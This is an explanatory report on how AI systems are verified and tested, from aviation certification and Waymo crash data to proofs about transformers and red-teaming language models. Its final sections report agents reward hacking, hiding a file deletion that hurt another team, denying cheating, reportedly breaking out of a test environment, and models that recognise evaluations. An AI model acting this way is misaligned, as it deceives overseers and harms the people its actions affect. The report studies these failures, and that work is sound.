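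The US Federal Aviation Administration published its *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance* in 2024 (AIN, 2025). The roadmap sets out principles, such as treating a system frozen before deployment differently from one that keeps learning in service, but doesn't specify what evidence a particular network needs. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

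An industry standard may fill part of the gap. As of August 2025, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish guidelines for airborne machine learning in June 2026. The Air Current describes the first version as covering only frozen models trained by supervised learning, so it too would exclude policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Proofs about a bearing-life estimator

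EASA and Collins Aerospace ran a joint project, ForMuLA, to test how far formal methods could meet these objectives, and reported on it in April 2023. They studied a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so the network controls nothing in flight.

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes turning the requirements into properties that a verifier can check. One is stability, which limits how much the estimate may change when the inputs change slightly. For example, if the network estimates 200 hours, a stability property might require the estimate to stay between 190 and 210 when every reading moves by up to 1%. Another is monotonicity, which roughly means that a worsening trend in a wear indicator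 over a window of time should not lengthen the estimated life.

Engineers want such properties to hold for every input the estimator could receive, but Kirov and colleagues checked them only in small regions around the points of a test dataset, to make efficient use of existing verifiers. They combined abstract interpretation, which encloses all possible outputs much as bound propagation does, with simulations to search for counterexamples. A successful proof covers every input in its region, but the network could still violate the property between regions. The researchers left for future work a mathematical bound on the error this approximation introduces.

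Making the problem manageable therefore meant giving up a proof over the whole input range. EASA's summary reports concrete evidence on stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but gives no figures for computing time or labour. It concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs. The estimator is now a benchmark in the yearly verification competition, for which Ladner and colleagues describe three versions of the network, again with local properties.

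Cofer says that the project also resulted in EASA validating formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for several key certification objectives. A manufacturer can therefore propose a proof as part of its evidence, but would still have to show that the regions covered by the proof include enough of the aircraft's operating conditions.

### Neural networks in the cockpit

No public record shows a neural network with formally proven properties in certified airborne use. The ACAS Xu networks, the usual subject of such proofs, were research prototypes. ACAS X's developers did use adversarial stress tests, but that system takes its advisories from precomputed tables, not a neural network.

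The product closest to certification in 2025 appears to have been PilotEye, a camera system from the company Daedalean that warns pilots of other aircraft, birds and parachutes. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that October that the FAA and EASA were both still assessing it. The report included a prediction that Daedalean's detector would "probably" be civil aviation's first safety-critical machine-learning product. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, an EASA official said that an AI traffic detector might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service.

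A certificate for PilotEye wouldn't mean that anyone had proved its network correct. Daedalean is seeking certification at level C, two steps below the most demanding level, and the system works alongside existing traffic-avoidance equipment. Cofer says that neural networks are good at vision but that it is one of the hardest functions to verify, partly because the networks are so large and the requirements are hard to state. For example, an engineer can specify the range of a speed sensor but has no formula that describes every image containing a glider.

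Cofer proposes starting with two easier kinds of system. If a failure would have only minor effects, testers could treat the network as a black box and check that it meets its requirements. If the network has only a few numerical inputs with known ranges, formal methods might support its use even at level A. In 2023 Cofer judged that complex networks could not yet meet the objectives for the higher levels.

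An experiment with a Boeing collision-avoidance network shows what a proof can contribute in the second case. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev used the verifier Marabou to prove that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it doesn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

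For demonstrations, the engineers added run-time assurance, a monitor that checks the network's plans during flight. It predicts the paths of the aircraft and the intruder, checks whether the network's plan keeps them apart, and can switch to a backup system's plan. The engineers also tested the monitor with a deliberately defective network. The monitor only has to detect a bad plan soon enough for the backup to work, rather than show that the network is safe in every situation. Much of the safety argument then depends on the monitor and the backup, which can be simpler, conventional programs.

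### Waymo's miles and crashes

Alphabet's Waymo has the longest record of carrying passengers on public roads with nobody behind the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, Traffic Injury Prevention, 2025) covers Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. The paper takes the company's crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal regulator and compares them with crashes by human drivers in the same places and on similar roads.

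| Crashes with other vehicles at intersections | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 96% | 87–99% |
| Airbag deployment | 91% | 76–98% |

The overall rate of crashes with suspected serious injuries was also significantly lower, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent. The researchers worked for Waymo, but outsiders can check the crash reports. The comparison is less certain than the intervals alone would indicate, because human drivers don't report all their minor crashes and the benchmark has to adjust for the missing ones. Still, only a very large error in that adjustment could explain a 96% difference.

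This is strong evidence because it comes from real streets, with real weather and other drivers, rather than from a simulator. It is much weaker evidence about deaths. By the end of September 2025, Waymo had reported 127 million driverless miles, and its cars had been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In both, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

If an analyst counts both deaths, the calculation behind the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper limit of 6.3/n, or about 5 deaths per 100 million miles. If the analyst counts neither, the limit is about 2.4. Both limits are above the human rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. Leaving out crashes that the Waymo didn't cause may be reasonable, but the analyst must then leave out the same kind of crash from the human figure, which lowers the human rate. City streets also have fewer deaths per mile than American roads as a whole, so the human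 rate for comparison should be lower still.

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, Waymo would need to drive 275 million miles with no deaths, as Kalra and Paddock calculated, or about 578 million with two. Its cars drove roughly 31 million miles between July and September 2025. At that pace, the fleet would pass 275 million miles around the end of 2026, or sooner if it kept growing.

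But these miles come from a series of software versions. An update could make the cars better at almost everything but worse in one rare situation without noticeably changing the overall crash rate. Crash counts also don't show causes. One car may hit a cyclist because it failed to detect the bicycle, and another because it predicted the bicycle's path wrongly, and these faults need different repairs.

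### The school-bus recall

In December 2025, Waymo recalled just over 3,000 vehicles because their software could let them pass a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. American drivers must normally wait, since children may be crossing the road. The federal regulator had opened an investigation in October, after a video showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. At least five happened after Waymo updated the software to fix the problem.

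Waymo had already tested its software on billions of simulated miles and tens of millions of real ones, but the failure still occurred. The passes had caused no injuries, so they didn't appear in the injury statistics. A car could pass buses this way many times and keep an excellent crash record until a child stepped in front of it. The school district could count the passes because it had cameras on its buses.

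As with KataGo's retraining against the ring attack, the update did not remove the failure. Searching for failures near the known cases, by varying the position of the bus, the lighting and the traffic, would test a repair more thoroughly than waiting for the next report.

### Proof as one item in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lets developers combine pieces of evidence that would not be enough on their own. NASA (2024) places formal methods among several kinds of evidence for learned components in aircraft. Cofer's list of tools includes formal methods, run-time assurance, and monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data.

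Waymo's 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* describes the company's approach, which covers hazards from the vehicle's design, its behaviour on the road and the running of the service. The approach draws on simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads, and doesn't rest on a proof about the neural networks. The lack of a proof is understandable, since nobody has a formal specification of everything the vehicle's cameras, lidar and radar might record in a city.

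Researchers have studied an approach to airborne machine learning in which developers argue that the stated requirements capture what people actually want, that the system meets those requirements under foreseeable conditions, and that anything else it does is harmless. A verifier can help most with the second claim. For example, it might prove that a car's planning software always stops the car when the perception system reports a school bus's flashing lights. Developers would still need to test whether the perception system reports those lights on a wet evening with the sun behind the bus.

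## How far proof and adversarial testing reach for language models

Researchers have proved statements about transformers, the type of network behind language models, but proofs cover less as models get larger. The table compares one result each from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), the vision-transformer benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, and *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025).

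| What the proof covers | Parameters | Size of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over every possible input | about 8,300 | four numbers from 0 to 63 |
| Small changes to every pixel of one image | up to 76,000 | 3,072 pixel values |
| How often replies to one prompt pass a check | 4 billion to 70 billion | replies of at most 16 or 32 tokens |

The largest model in the last row is nearly a million times the size of the models in the row above. But its guarantee covers only one prompt and no longer applies if a single word changes.

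### Why transformers are hard to bound

An attention layer lets each token draw on the others. It computes a score s_j for every token j and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K)).

The layer's output is the average of the tokens' values under these weights. Suppose three tokens have the values −1, 0 and 1, and each score can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. A verifier that bounds each weight separately finds that the first can be as high as 79% and the last as low as 6%, which gives a lower bound of −0.72 on the output. The true minimum is −0.68, because the two weights can't reach these limits together. The middle token's score would have to be −1 for the first weight to reach 79%, and 1 for the last to fall to 6%.

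*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to find this minimum exactly. There is always a worst case that gives the highest possible scores to the tokens with the smallest values and the lowest possible scores to the rest. After sorting the tokens, a verifier needs to try only K + 1 cutoffs, or four in this example. One test used small models that distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, with each image cut into 49 patches that serve as tokens. At a radius of 0.03, the method raised the share of images with a proof from 46.5% to 92.5%. With all ten digits and 16 patches, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

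Longer inputs remain a problem. On artificial attention layers, the method proved 18% of cases with four tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. This is partly because the bounds are loose, but the worst cases that attacks found also came closer to real failures as the number of tokens grew, which left a smaller safety margin to prove.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can do better using only the range of each score. Each score is a product of two quantities from the same input, and the ranges leave out that connection, as interval bounds do in other networks.

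Text is also difficult to verify because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel's brightness can. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a verifier can check a small box of values around that list. But almost no point in the box corresponds to any text, and a harmless synonym may lie far outside it. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the general mismatch between real inputs and the numbers a network receives. A verifier can avoid this mismatch by checking word substitutions directly, but even ten options for each of 20 words produce 10^20 sentences to check.

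A language model also has far more possible outputs than a classifier. It usually samples each token from the probabilities it calculates and adds that token to its next input, so a proof about its behaviour has to cover a tree of possible replies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^160 sequences of 32 tokens.

### Proofs based on understanding the network

Bound propagation uses a network's weights but no information about the method the network has learned. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten proofs by working out that method first, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention layer, to take four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. On average, the models were correct on 99.92% of inputs.

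The models had learned to attend more to larger numbers and to copy whatever they attended to. Attention to a number rose about 3.4-fold for each increase of 1. If the largest number is 50 and the other three are 48, the 50 gets about 80% of the attention.

Because of this structure, a proof doesn't have to run the model on every sequence. For example, Gross and colleagues prove that the model must get the sequence 12, 30, 50, 7 right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, namely those that end in 7, contain 50, and include at most one of 12 and 30. The shorter proof takes about 2^25 arithmetic operations, four million times fewer than the roughly 2^47 needed to try every sequence, and still guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

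Even shorter proofs gave much weaker guarantees. The best of those with about 2^21 operations proved 70.2%, and some proved practically nothing. These proofs replace parts of the network with approximations and must assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The combined errors were small in the real networks, but Gross and colleagues had no short argument for why, and they suspect there often is none.

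Depth makes this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how researchers could in principle build such a proof for a larger model from features found by an interpretability tool. At each layer, its bound multiplies the error from the previous layer by the most that the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, then adds the layer's own error. If every layer can double that distance, an initial error of 0.001 grows to about 1 after ten layers, and large language models have many more layers than that.

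The specification also determines which failures a proof rules out. A proof of 95.3% accuracy covers every input but still allows failure on one in 21. Other recent studies prove more limited claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether one circuit, a small part of a network, always makes the same decision as a simple program within a stated set of inputs. It explicitly doesn't attempt to verify whole language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about where a model directs its attention that hold for all small changes to an input, whereas researchers had usually examined one input at a time.

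### Guarantees about replies to a prompt

Wadhwa and colleagues fix the prompt so that they don't have to bound the network. Running the model then gives the probability of every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. Their verifier, BEAVER, explores the tree of replies and separately adds up the probabilities of those that pass a check and those that fail it. If the passing replies found so far total 60% and the failing ones 24%, the chance of a passing reply must be between 60% and 76%, whatever the unexplored replies contain.

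BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished reply. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order needs fewer runs of the model to settle every reply above a chosen probability.

The BEAVER paper tested five openly available models on three tasks, with 300 adversarial prompts for each. It checked whether replies leaked a real email address, contained insecure code, or scored as toxic. A prompt counted as risky if the model's reply failed the check more than 10% of the time, and as safe otherwise. On the code task, BEAVER proved 155 prompts risky and 25 safe for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, and left 120 undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes. On the toxicity task, it proved 279 prompts risky for the same model, while a verifier that sampled replies at random and added up their probabilities proved only 34.

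A limit of 10% is lenient when failures are serious, and BEAVER can't yet verify a much stricter one. On the toxicity task, it left about a fifth of the probability of Llama's replies unexplored on average, so it could not have confirmed a failure rate of one in a million. It would leave more unexplored with longer replies.

Wadhwa and colleagues also studied two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On the code task, when the code drafted in the reasoning passed the check, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the risk.

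Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, prove only a lower limit on the probability of a harmful reply to a prompt, by adding up the probabilities of the harmful replies they find. This limit can show that a prompt is dangerous but never that it is safe. Ordinary sampling also gives an upper limit, but only at a stated level of confidence. If the sample contains no harmful reply, the lower limit from sampling is zero.

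*Lumos* (2025) covers many prompts at once but relies entirely on sampling. It reports with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a stated distribution of adversarial prompts. BEAVER can combine a proof for each sampled prompt with a statistical statement about the rest. In the email task, it finds with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts are risky for each of the five models.

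### The dispute over specifications

The checks in these studies are simple programs, such as a list of addresses or a toxicity classifier. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Researchers disagree about whether this rules out proofs of safety for more capable systems.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that such proofs are possible with three components. A safety specification defines which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions lead to those effects. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification in that model, or that the probability of a violation is below a stated limit. The paper argues for this approach because testing is weak. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within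 a day of release.

A proof can cover a network's outputs instead of its weights. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the proposal, describes a powerful AI that never acts directly but submits its outputs to a checker, which verifies that they meet the specification. This avoids having to prove bounds on a transformer, but safety then depends entirely on the specification, the world model and the checker.

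In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this showed only that the program had no internal faults of certain kinds. It couldn't guarantee a safe landing or even rule out a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson also argues that many harms are hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context, so requiring every statement to be true wouldn't be enough to prevent misinformation.

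As an example from biology, Dickson says that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus and a human body for years, whereas one of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes.

Defenders of the proposal reply that a world model can be rough as long as it errs on the side of caution. For a virus, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests checking only whether any of its proteins could let it into a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect people, so there is no need to simulate a human body. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, much as a loose relaxation leaves true properties unproved. It also wouldn't cover other dangers, such as a gene for a toxin. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers proofs about biology far out of reach and likens the advances they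 would require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Dickson also describes the proposal's supporters as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe points out that Dalrymple and colleagues allow the specification to include probabilities of harm. This answers the charge of overpromising, but a probability is only as reliable as the world model used to calculate it.

Specifying harm can be difficult even when the whole environment is software. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* imagines a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. A proof that ruled this out would need a description of every system the program might contact. Proving that the program itself behaves as intended is much easier, because its designers can write down what they intend.

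The two sides disagree less about chatbots. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that chatbots are a poor fit for the approach, since natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. It proposes starting with power grids, supply chains and software for critical infrastructure. It also aims to contain systems that might manipulate people, but a critic in the comments asks how anyone would build a cautious mathematical model of human psychology. If nobody can, the approach is limited to tasks whose results don't depend on persuading people, and it is unclear how much useful work that leaves.

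### What AI-written proofs change

Dickson expected AI to help more with proving statements than with modelling the world. AI has advanced very quickly at proving. In 2024 Steve Omohundro, a supporter of provable safety, relayed forecasts that AI would prove theorems as well as a PhD by 2026. By late 2026, AI systems had settled problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, in several cases with proofs checked by a program such as Lean.

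People can trust a machine-checked proof without trusting its author. Omohundro suggests that an untrusted AI could submit proofs with its code or designs, and a trusted program would check the proofs before anyone used the work. This could make verified software common. The operating-system kernel seL4 already has a full formal proof, but such work has required so much labour that few projects attempt it. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes AI-built verified software, though not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

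Making proofs easier to produce doesn't settle what to prove, and a proof about a flawed world model will still pass the checker. AI can help write world models and look for gaps in them, as *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes, but people still have to compare the models with measurements. Some true statements about networks also probably have no short proof for an AI to find.

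### Training against attackers

Adversarial testing requires only a way to recognise a failure, so researchers can apply it to models of any size. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) deliberately chose a simple failure to prevent, in which a model that continues stories describes someone being injured. They trained a classifier to block such continuations, paid contractors to find ones it missed, and retrained it on those examples.

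Even before this adversarial training, the filter reduced the share of injurious continuations on ordinary stories from about 2.4% to 0.003%. This was close to the lowest rate the researchers could measure, so further training could show little improvement on those stories. It did slow down attacks. Contractors took 26 minutes instead of 13 to find a failure with a special tool, and 44 minutes instead of 20 without it. An attacker with about twice the time could therefore expect to do as well as before, even though the training targeted only one narrow kind of failure.

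Later researchers automated the attacker with reinforcement learning. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker rewarded only for provoking bad answers tends to settle on a few prompts that work. Adding a reward for novelty led it to find a wider range of failures, including failures in a model trained extensively on human preferences.

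Strong attackers can also overturn earlier evidence that a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, using reinforcement learning and other methods to adapt attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. KataGo's defences were also vulnerable to new attacks, even though they stopped the ones they were trained on.

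### How often agents cheat

Tests of language-model agents also look for failures that occur without an attacker, such as reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one run, an agent had to free up storage space that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

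| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and show that developers can make cheating much less common. The test is much weaker evidence about rare failures. If a model doesn't cheat in five runs of one variant, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its cheating rate on that variant is below about 45%. The average over 25 scenarios is more precise, but it covers only those scenarios, not the mix of tasks that users assign.

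Other tests have found much more cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks each and examined every run. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Earlier audits of similar tests had reported cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs.

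Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one version of the instructions. Measured rates therefore depend heavily on the tasks, the instructions and how carefully someone reads the logs.

Whether cheating on small tasks predicts worse behaviour is harder to establish. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that it does. One reason to take this view seriously is an Anthropic study from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes that study and a July case in which OpenAI agents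 looking for answers to a cybersecurity test left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### When a model recognises a test

All these rates come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is in one. Suppose a model cheats in a share c of ordinary runs. In a test, it recognises what is happening in a share r of the runs and never cheats in those. The measured rate is then

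(1 − r)·c.

If the measured rate is 0.8%, c is 0.8% if the model never recognises the test, 8% if it recognises 90% of the test runs, and 80% if it recognises 99%. More runs of the same test give a more precise estimate of the product but can't separate r from c. The 3/n rule has the same problem, because a thousand clean test runs are weak evidence of how the model behaves in use if it recognised nearly all of them.

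OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. The model also has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. These findings don't show that recognising tests caused the low rate. The model may behave the same way even when it recognises a test, and it may not recognise the tracker's tasks as tests.

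More realistic tests can reduce r. For example, OpenAI's method of replaying recent user conversations gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented scenario does. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone will always have difficulty ruling out a system that detects the test and adjusts its behaviour. A proof wouldn't have this weakness because it covers every input in a set, whether or not the model treats that input as a test. However, no one has such a proof for a large language model.

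Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR said its best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

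METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR agreed mostly because of limited model capabilities, so its agreement gives little reassurance about more capable models.
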